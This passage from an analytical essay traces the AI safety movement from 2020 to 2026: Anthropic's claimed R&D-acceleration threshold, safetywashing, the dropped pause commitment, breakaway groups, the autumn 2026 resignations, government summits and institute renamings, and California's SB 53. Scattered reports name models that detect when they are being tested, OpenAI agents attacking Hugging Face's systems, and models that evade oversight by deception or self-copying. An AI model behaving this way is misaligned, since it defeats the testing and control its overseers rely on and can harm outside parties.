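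METR then spent 11 weeks studying the question, using internal data and about 15 interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. AP (2026) summarized the finding in one sentence the same day, saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted the limit to well-defined tasks.

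METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that it looked "already" crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

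Both METR papers appeared on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic amended its prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company had written the day before that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. But an organization with a threshold of exactly two and an estimate between 1.1 and 2.9 has a lot of discretion over when to announce that it has crossed the threshold. The old commitment to pause had ended more than eight months earlier.

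Outsiders also had to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Krueger's assurance problem therefore applies to the company as well as the model, since the public must judge both and sees only part of the evidence on either.

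### Safetywashing

Critics use the word "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary product development, or weak precautions, as progress on safety. In a 2024 paper, *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and elsewhere made this charge testable. They combined each model's scores on general tests into a single measure of ability, then checked how closely scores on safety tests followed that measure across models. More capable models tended to do better on many of the safety tests, so a company could report progress on those tests merely by building a more powerful model.

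Training on human feedback is hard to classify by this test because it made models more useful and also made them refuse some harmful requests. It can reasonably count as both product development and safety work. The charge is fairer when a company treats the result as evidence about dangers the training did not address, such as a model that behaves well only while people are watching.

### Evidence or commercial interest

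Anthropic (2026) defended version 3.0 as a response to what it had learned from real models. It had expected that a model would clearly cross a threshold and that this would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models entered what it called a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests does not show that a model could help someone make a weapon, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended.

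Anthropic gave two further reasons. Governments had turned toward economic growth and competition, and no single company could provide some of the protections it had envisaged for higher levels. It cited a study in which RAND, a research organization, judged that the strongest security standard was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said that it could have defined levels 4 and 5 loosely enough to guarantee compliance, but that this would have defeated the purpose. That is a fair point in its favour, since it would have attracted less criticism if it had quietly weakened the standards instead of openly retreating.

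Critics attribute the change to competition, which the company has also cited. Semafor reports that an executive told *Time* it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", and Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" to Business Insider. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise from an AI company worthless. A member of the company's board defended the change as an end to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would later want to get free, and a promise to pause is likewise useful only if it holds when rivals are moving ahead.

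Timing points to different causes for different changes. The new sense of "alignment" followed a new kind of system, which suggests learning, but OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in the same year, so commercial interest could also explain it. Christiano and his colleagues developed the method three years before it had customers, which favours learning as the initial cause. Commercial interest better explains why companies kept using such a reassuring word for a model that merely behaves well in tests.

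Anthropic gave three reasons for dropping the pause. One, its discovery that tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous, is real evidence about AI and justifies replacing sharp thresholds with longer arguments. It does not justify dropping the pause, because uncertainty about a grave danger is usually a reason for more caution. Anthropic itself reasoned this way when it applied the level 3 protections as a precaution. The other two reasons, which concern rivals and governments, do count against pausing alone. They may be good reasons, if a careful company that falls behind only lets careless ones lead. But they would be just as convenient for a company that mainly wanted revenue, and the timing is consistent with either motive.

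People at Anthropic set out the original argument at length in August. Two months later, in Mowshowitz's reading, the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Two months is too short for the argument to have been lost in retelling, which suggests that the difference came from the audience, which was now investors.

The November statement is harder to classify. An admission that AI is speeding up its own development could alarm regulators, but some investors would have welcomed it because, according to Mowshowitz, the business plan in the prospectus depends on that acceleration. A company selling shares can also face lawsuits for leaving out important facts, and Anthropic had already warned in an earlier amendment that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Securities law may therefore have prompted the announcement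 as much as the safety policy did.

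## Splits and breakaway groups, 2020 to 2026

People who thought their organization was handling the danger of AI badly sometimes left it, and a few founded rivals. Sutton and Chaves found that churches split more often soon after merging or creating a new central body. Zald and Ash expected an established core to grow cautious and its breakaway groups to be more radical. In AI, "radical" can mean holding more strictly to the original fear or making stronger demands. A company that talks more about extinction than its rivals while building the same kind of AI is radical only in the first sense.

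### From OpenAI to Anthropic

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving with several colleagues. The company expected the group's new project to focus less on products and more on research. The group founded Anthropic in 2021. They believed that others would build powerful AI even if they did not, so people who took the danger seriously should be among the builders.

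OpenAI changed substantially in the two years before the split. It set up a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019 and received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft that July. In June 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3, and in September it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the model. The split came three months later, about when Sutton and Chaves would have expected one.

Amodei has denied that the Microsoft deal was the reason. In a 2024 interview he said that he had not objected to selling GPT-3 either, and that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when you could pursue your own. His denial may well be true, since a large partnership makes it more important who is in charge, even to people who favour it. But Anthropic has since taken billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, so its founders would have little reason to dwell on any doubts they once had about such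 deals.

At first Anthropic was more cautious than OpenAI. It trained a chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up competition. It started selling Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had made such products common. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first public sale of shares, on 19 November 2026, raised more than $81 billion and was the largest ever. Within six years of the split, Anthropic had become one of the organizations that other people in AI safety campaign against. The day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement about the risks the company was taking, and more than 1,000 people have signed it.

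OpenAI lost a second group in 2024. The previous November, its board had dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, then reinstated him five days later when nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted for the dismissal. He resigned in May 2024, as did Jan Leike, who led a team with him working on how to control superintelligence. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported Leike's complaint that products had come before safety. Leike joined Anthropic. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

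These departures fit the finding about consolidation better than Anthropic's founding does, because Altman had just won a struggle for control. Neither man concluded that people should stop building powerful AI.

An AI company can use shares to keep staff from leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose equity worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth as a result. OpenAI dropped such terms after they became public.

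### MIRI turns to campaigning

MIRI turned to campaigning as an institution rather than through a schism. By the end of 2020 it had concluded that its main line of research had largely failed. In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would probably not survive, and in January 2024 the institute announced that it would put policy and communications ahead of research. It wanted an international agreement to halt the development of smarter AI. Later that year its agent foundations mathematicians left to continue their research elsewhere.

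MIRI hardened its message, whereas under the Weber-Michels model an institute more than twenty years old, with paid staff and a stalled goal, should have softened it. MIRI had the money to do this because in 2021 an anonymous donor had given it about $15.6 million in cryptocurrency and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, had given another $4.4 million. It therefore did not depend on Open Philanthropy, which had doubts about its research. The donations came before the new strategy and from existing supporters, so MIRI is unlikely to have changed its message to raise money. It had more likely learned from seeing its own research fail while language models improved quickly.

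The mathematicians who left were milder than the institute, at least in their tactics. Zald and Ash expected the opposite.

### PauseAI and Stop AI

Until 2023, people who worried about AI mostly took jobs in companies, governments and think tanks, an approach that Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls an "inside game". In spring 2023 Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started PauseAI, which wants governments to stop the training of the most powerful models until someone knows how to make them safe. Holly Elmore, who had worked at a think tank linked to effective altruism, set up an American branch. PauseAI recruited people who had read the arguments and wanted to protest; it was not formed by a faction leaving another organization.

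Few people came to PauseAI's protests. In May 2024 it held them in 13 countries, but only about 20 people attended the one in London. About 60 gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office in the summer of 2025. Elmore has said that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". Felix de Simone, organizing director of PauseAI US, told Transformer that the group welcomes people with any worry about AI, as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. He wants to keep the support of both political parties, because he saw climate change become a partisan issue in the United States.

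PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. In 2024 a few activists in the San Francisco area who had protested alongside PauseAI founded Stop AI, which demands a permanent ban instead of a pause. Its members blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices and expected the police to arrest them. Stop AI is the clearest example in AI of the radical splinter that Zald and Ash described. Its founding resembles that of Earth First!, which was started by people who had tired of lobbying.

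It is harder to say whether Stop AI's split from PauseAI supports the finding about consolidation. Sutton and Chaves counted the founding of a denomination as a consolidation, and PauseAI was only about a year old when Stop AI appeared. But any split in such a young group must come soon after its founding. PauseAI's rule against illegal acts probably explains the split better, since it left people who wanted to break the law no way to do so inside the group.

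Some activists wanted stronger protests that were still legal. Michael Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices in 2025, told Transformer that a short PauseAI protest he had attended was too easy for a company to ignore. He thought putting pressure on a company meant coming back every day and "actually being annoying".

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat that a senior member of Stop AI had allegedly made. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned violence. Stop AI said that the man had attacked another member and renounced non-violence, and that it had expelled him and warned the police. Cathy Rogers, of the research group Social Change Lab, told Transformer that hardliners can help a movement by drawing attention to its subject. She gave the example of Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks were unpopular but made home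 insulation a national issue, which let more moderate groups win changes in policy. But she said violence can "bring the whole movement down". The writer Anton Leicht feared that the public would associate reasonable organizations with protesters it regards as cranks.

Neither effect is easy to see in this case. Many American and British politicians took up AI risk less than a year after the lockdown, so the lockdown evidently did not discredit the subject, but the politicians were reacting to other events.

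### The Zizians

The Zizians were a small group around a blogger who wrote under the name Ziz. They came from the community of LessWrong readers in the San Francisco Bay Area and combined strict veganism with unusual theories about decision-making and the mind. In 2019 police arrested four of them at a protest against MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, a related training organization. The group accused both organizations of betraying their principles.

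US authorities have linked people associated with the group to six deaths between 2022 and 2025: a landlord in California, a married couple in Pennsylvania, a Border Patrol agent in Vermont and two of the group's own associates. By 2025 several people faced charges, including for murder. None of the victims worked in AI. The community the group came from had been warning people about it for years. The group's demands on its members fit the prediction that exclusive organizations split more often, but the group was too small and unusual to support any general claim about movements.

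### The retreat from effective altruism

Many people in AI safety stopped calling themselves effective altruists without breaking with anyone. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors, later went to prison for fraud. In November 2023 many people blamed effective altruism for Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, because two of the directors who voted for it had ties to the movement.

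In 2025 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told *Wired* that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it rather outdated. The careers organization 80,000 Hours, which had been founded to compare good causes, announced that April that it would concentrate on AI. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Some local groups also took names that did not mention effective altruism.

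Concern for reputation is the obvious explanation for the new names, but it explains the new priorities less well. 80,000 Hours said that AI as capable as people might arrive by 2030, and if so, an organization that compares causes has a good reason to focus on AI. Effective altruism had no schism because it has no membership to resign from. People left one at a time, as Zald and Ash expected of inclusive movements.

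The change to neutral names may still affect ideas. Someone who enters AI safety through a group with a neutral name may never hear the argument about how to do the most good with limited money and time that led its founders there. Newcomers would then agree with older members about working on AI safety, but could easily disagree with them about which projects matter.

### The resignations of autumn 2026

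On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He also did not think private companies should decide on their own to develop such powerful AI.

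Coxon criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he thought that OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing because they trusted no rival to be as responsible. Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic on more or less that belief. Coxon was therefore rejecting the company's original doctrine, whereas the radicals in Zald and Ash's theory leave because an organization has abandoned its doctrine.

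In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected it to: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received his shares, though he still owned OpenAI shares. He also described models that detected when people were testing them, which he called an everyday fact of the work.

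In Anthropic's official reply, quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson defended the company, saying it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The spokesperson also said the industry should find a lawful way to jointly pace the release of powerful models. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, though he considered the risk from current models low. He wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that the more senior employees were, the more they worried.

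The people who stayed and the people who left largely agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether to keep working there. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's post, took a middle course by arranging to join METR. He wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that even holding AI progress at its current pace could be a win. He thought the tools for this could be built, but that politicians would not act while only the companies could see what their most advanced systems were doing. He therefore wanted more disclosure, stricter reporting of accidents and near-misses, and independent checks.

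David Robinson, who had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, criticized the company's management in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October and called its culture broken. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its protections, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He argued that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. His main example was an incident that summer in which a large number of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

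Robinson wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where backup systems stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) adds that he did not think new laws would be enough without a new science of controlling autonomous agents. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Its actions gave this reply some support, since it had recently cancelled a model because of problems found in testing and had stopped training its most advanced ones. But Robinson was criticizing the method of stopping after a problem appears.

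Five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, asked researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies. Bengio (2026), in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, admitted that people inside have far more information and resources than the public, but he thought their safety work was failing to slow the race. He said he had once avoided the question himself, believing what he needed to believe to continue his research. He had a stake in their decision because he had founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he told readers that it lacked "people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

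Bengio and those who stay disagree mainly about what safety staff achieve inside a company. If they make dangerous decisions less likely, their departure leaves those decisions to less careful people, but if they mostly make the next model easier to sell, their departure might slow the company down. Bengio's view is supported by the history of training on human feedback, which began as safety research and helped create ChatGPT. But Hubinger's statement that Anthropic lacked a plan carried more weight because he still worked there.

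The people who resigned mostly talked about competition and about what the models had done that summer. No merger or new partnership explains their resignations, and new evidence about AI seems to have mattered more than any change in who ran the companies. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, which may have added to the pressure. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak, though nobody has reported a link to Robinson's departure.

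The core did not simply grow more conservative, either. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that in July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, had asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. After Coxon's post, chief executives called for a slowdown too, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. Michels would have seen them as leaders putting themselves at the head of a movement they could not suppress. The executives may also have been sincere, since a slowdown that binds everyone hurts a company much less than stopping alone.

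The publicity a departure receives is a poor measure of its importance. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, while Leike's in 2024 had 6.1 million, although Leike was far more senior and made a similar complaint. Lichtenberg suggests that public anger about data centres had made people receptive to the warning, and that they then repeated it because others were doing so. A list of well-known resignations will therefore include many from 2026 and few from earlier years, even if researchers were leaving for the same reasons all along.

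### Do the splits follow the predicted pattern?

In April 2025, three former researchers from Epoch AI, a group that measures and forecasts AI progress, launched Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work. Epoch had received much of its money from Open Philanthropy, and some people in AI safety were angry that former Epoch staff now wanted to speed up AI.

| Departure | Preceding change in control or strategy | Time between them | Position of the leavers |
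|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders from OpenAI, December 2020 | Exclusive licence to Microsoft | 3 months | More cautious at first |
| Sutskever and Leike from OpenAI, May 2024 | Altman's reinstatement | 6 months | More cautious, still building AI |
| MIRI's mathematicians, 2024 | Turn to campaigning | Less than a year | Milder in tactics |
| Stop AI from PauseAI, 2024 | Founding of PauseAI | About a year | More radical |
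| Mechanize from Epoch AI, 2025 | None known | | In favour of faster development |

The timing of the five departures is only weak support for Sutton and Chaves. Four came within about a year of some change in control or strategy, but AI organizations change so often that almost any date falls within a year of a new partnership, a restructuring or a dispute over leadership. Sutton and Chaves could compare the years after a consolidation with many quiet years, but nobody has assembled such a record for AI. There is also a clear case against their explanation, because no organized faction left over safety when Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023.

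The idea that radical groups split from a moderate core fits these cases less well. Only Stop AI clearly matches it. Anthropic matched it for about two years, and the people who left MIRI and Epoch AI moved toward less radical positions.

Money probably explains much of this. Someone who leaves an AI company to train powerful models needs billions of dollars, and investors give that only to people who intend to build something. Those who want development to stop can campaign, teach or join an organization that evaluates models, but none of these makes them a rival to the company they left. The breakaway groups that grew large were therefore bound to be fairly moderate, whatever the people who resigned believed.

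### AI ethics has its own origins

AI safety and AI ethics have separate origins, so their quarrel is not a schism, although both fields study harm from AI and use the word "alignment". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. AI ethics researchers examined systems already in use, for instance by showing in 2018 that commercial software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men.

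The best-known break in AI ethics was between Timnit Gebru and Google, where she co-led the AI ethics team. Google told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove its employees' names. She lost her job after the dispute, in December 2020, and founded DAIR a year later. The split came just after an attempt to impose control, much as Sutton and Chaves would have predicted, but it happened at Google and did not involve the founding community.

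Many AI ethics researchers argue that talk of extinction takes money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Some engineers reply that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a system.

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on either subject. They classified 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed, depending on which field's keywords each paper contained. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together.

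Their main result is that 83.1 percent of the links joined authors in the same field. The figure was 73.5 percent for links involving a safety researcher and 68.2 percent for links involving an ethics researcher. The total can be higher than both because a link across the divide counts against each field separately but only once in the total. For every such link there were 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 links within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics, so

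(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831

This sum works only if everyone belongs to one of two groups, but the study counted 51 percent of these authors as mixed. Roytburg and Miller cannot have left the mixed authors out, because an author with only pure safety papers and an author with only pure ethics papers could never have shared a paper, and there would be no links between the two fields. They must have placed mixed authors in the field those authors leaned toward. Their statement that four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively in one field is therefore too strong.

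The method also makes some separation inevitable. Authors get their labels from their papers, so two people who write a paper together automatically get more similar labels. Roytburg and Miller checked their result against networks with randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling removes this effect, so the comparison cannot correct for it.

They also describe the connection between the fields as fragile, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors from one field to the other. With shuffled labels, the figure was still 52.9 percent. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, it fell to zero in both the real network and the shuffled one. Most of this fragility therefore comes from how scientists collaborate and would appear between almost any two groups. Chains of up to five links connected only 16.9 percent of pairs from opposite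 fields, against an expected 21.5 percent, which is better evidence of a divide. This gap is real but modest, and it is consistent with two neighbouring fields that were never a single field.

### Accelerationism

Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 among mostly pseudonymous Twitter accounts, and its name is a parody of effective altruism. Its leading writer, whom *Forbes* identified in 2023 as the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argued that the laws of physics favour the growth of intelligence and energy use, so trying to slow AI is futile and harmful. The investor Marc Andreessen argued more simply, in a manifesto in October 2023, that AI will save lives and people will die if it is delayed. He listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considered enemies.

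Sociologists call a movement that organizes against another one a countermovement, and expect it to appear when the first movement starts to succeed. The timing of effective accelerationism (e/acc) fits this pattern. Few people had heard of it before 2023, when thousands signed a call to pause the training of more powerful AI systems and governments began to discuss the risk of extinction. Most of its supporters had never belonged to an AI safety organization, so they were not breaking away from one.

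Their position is an old one in the history of AI risk. The founding community also wanted AI developed quickly at first, but gave up that goal in the early 2000s. People with little connection to that community took up the idea twenty years later.

By then the idea also had wealthy supporters with a financial interest in it. Transformer reports that Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It is a network of political committees that supports candidates who favour AI and opposes those who do not. Its backers included Andreessen's investment firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Less than a year later, OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter asking the government for tools to slow AI development.

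## Governments adopt and rename the subject, 2023 to 2026

Governments had only just taken up AI risk when accelerationists set out to oppose them. From 2023 to 2025, officials kept parts of the founding community's argument but left out most of its vocabulary. In 2026, American politicians revived the community's most extreme word, "superintelligence", and used it to refer to several different things.

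### Four summits and a scientific report

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, to identify next steps for "the safe development of frontier AI" (UK Government, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023). The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They warned of misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and said the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic". They did not use the words "existential", "extinction" or "superintelligence".

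The hosts knew the stronger version of the argument. In a speech the week before, Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, and he had mentioned superintelligence. The declaration needed the consent of many governments that had never accepted this argument, so its wording seems to have been softened to suit them, rather than because part of the argument was lost as it spread.

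The delegates also shifted the discussion from superintelligence to frontier AI, which they defined mainly as general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the abilities of today's most advanced ones. No machine in 2023 was more intelligent than people, so governments had no superintelligence to test. But some models always qualify as frontier AI because the definition compares them with other models, so officials could start testing them that year. The new term left open whether the danger depends on AI becoming more intelligent than people.

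At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments came closer to the original argument. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU wrote of models that might "evade human oversight" by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. Sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. China did not sign the ministers' statement, so the more specific text had narrower support.

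France dropped "safety" from the title of the February 2025 summit in Paris and called it the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The word "sustainable" had earlier helped governments endorse environmentalism without giving up growth, and it was useful here for much the same reason. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", while the British government complained that the statement did not adequately address national security.

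India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. One of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI, and most of the others dealt with access to AI and its use in development. More than 80 countries and organizations, this time including the United States, endorsed the final declaration.

| Summit | Danger in the joint text | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | "Catastrophic" harm and "issues of control" | Frontier AI, with present harms beside it |
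| Seoul, 2024 | "Severe risks", including models that evade oversight | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, 2025 | Risks to the integrity of information | Access, work and the environment |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Security and trust, in general terms | Sharing the benefits of AI |

The founding community's argument lasted longer in the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned but did not negotiate line by line. After Bletchley, a minister told the UK Parliament that Yoshua Bengio would lead this report on the state of the science, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. It puts loss of control among the malfunctions, alongside bias and unreliable answers. But it also explains how loss of control might happen, and reports that some experts find it implausible,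 some find it likely, and others think it improbable but severe enough to deserve attention. A declaration that every government must accept cannot include such a disagreement. However, a minister can welcome the whole report and act only on the chapters about fraud and cyberattacks.

### Two institutes and five names

Britain also launched an AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, to test models and do research. Its founding paper listed loss of control, misuse and harm to society among its subjects. Krueger, one of its founding research directors, recalls in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that his counterpart, Yarin Gal, accepted the label "AI safety" for his own work but not "existential safety". So the institute employed people with both ideas of safety from the start.

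On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced that it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute's chairman and chief scientist stayed. That July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, and it continued to study whether models could deceive the people testing them.

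To the founding community, most of what Britain removed from the subject had been added by other people. Krueger writes that developers of language models made racial and gender bias a major focus of their early safety work, which helped the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry dismiss the whole subject as "wokeness". If he is right, the breadth that won "AI safety" allies around 2015 made it easier to dismiss ten years later. He thinks the resulting change to "security" was partly a matter of presentation.

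The writer Anton Leicht warned campaigners against merely renaming AI safety as AI security. He imagined "Paul, head of AI security" visiting Congress, where people would soon notice that he resembled "Saul, head of AI safety". Paul would then need a better explanation of the difference than that Republicans like the word "security". In reply to Leicht's post, one reader suggested that safety concerns the harm we might do to others, while security concerns the harm others might do to us. The original danger, a superintelligence that escaped control, does not fit either definition well, because it would threaten its makers along with everyone else. The reader avoided this problem by treating AI itself as a "potential adversary", which is closer to Bostrom's argument than anything in the Paris statement.

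The American institute changed more. President Biden's administration had set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and in 2024 the safety institute hired Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and the institute's director left the following month. In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess the AI systems of rival countries, and to guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules. The center stayed in NIST, kept its voluntary testing agreements with companies, and continued to work with the British institute. One of its first large publications evaluated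 models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less secure than American ones.

The word "demonstrable" narrowed the remit more than "innovation" did. The founding community had feared a system that would behave well in tests, so that nobody could demonstrate the danger in time. A body that waits for a demonstration can still find that a model helps someone make a virus or breaks into a computer, but it has less reason to study a model that has done nothing wrong yet.

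By November 2026 the American body had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the center is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carried the same story. Both outlets' headlines still called it the center for AI safety. In August the White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models but had not released the text, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. The end of the center's publishing probably matters more than either change of name, since outsiders can no longer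 check what it tests for.

### From a fear to a statute

A declaration can leave its main words undefined, but a court needs to know who must do what, and how anyone can tell whether they did it. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, answers these questions for what it calls "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

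- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The last item is the founding community's fear, but the law covers it only when the casualties or damage are large enough. The death threshold is a convention, and the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set it at 100 people. Human extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people, roughly 160 million times California's threshold, but California's law treats it the same as an incident that kills 51. People who worry about existential risk usually multiply the size of a loss by its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction then amounts to 8,200 expected deaths, far above the threshold, but a judge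 might well decide that such a small chance is not "material".

California's definition excludes some existential risks. Several of the newer arguments involve a gradual loss of human influence, with no single incident. An AI that took power without killing anyone or causing much damage would be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, since humanity would permanently lose control of its future, but it might not meet California's. Legislators had a good reason for this gap, because courts cannot measure the loss of humanity's future the way they can count deaths and financial losses.

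Most of the duties in SB 53 apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that trains powerful models with less computation can therefore avoid them. Covered developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

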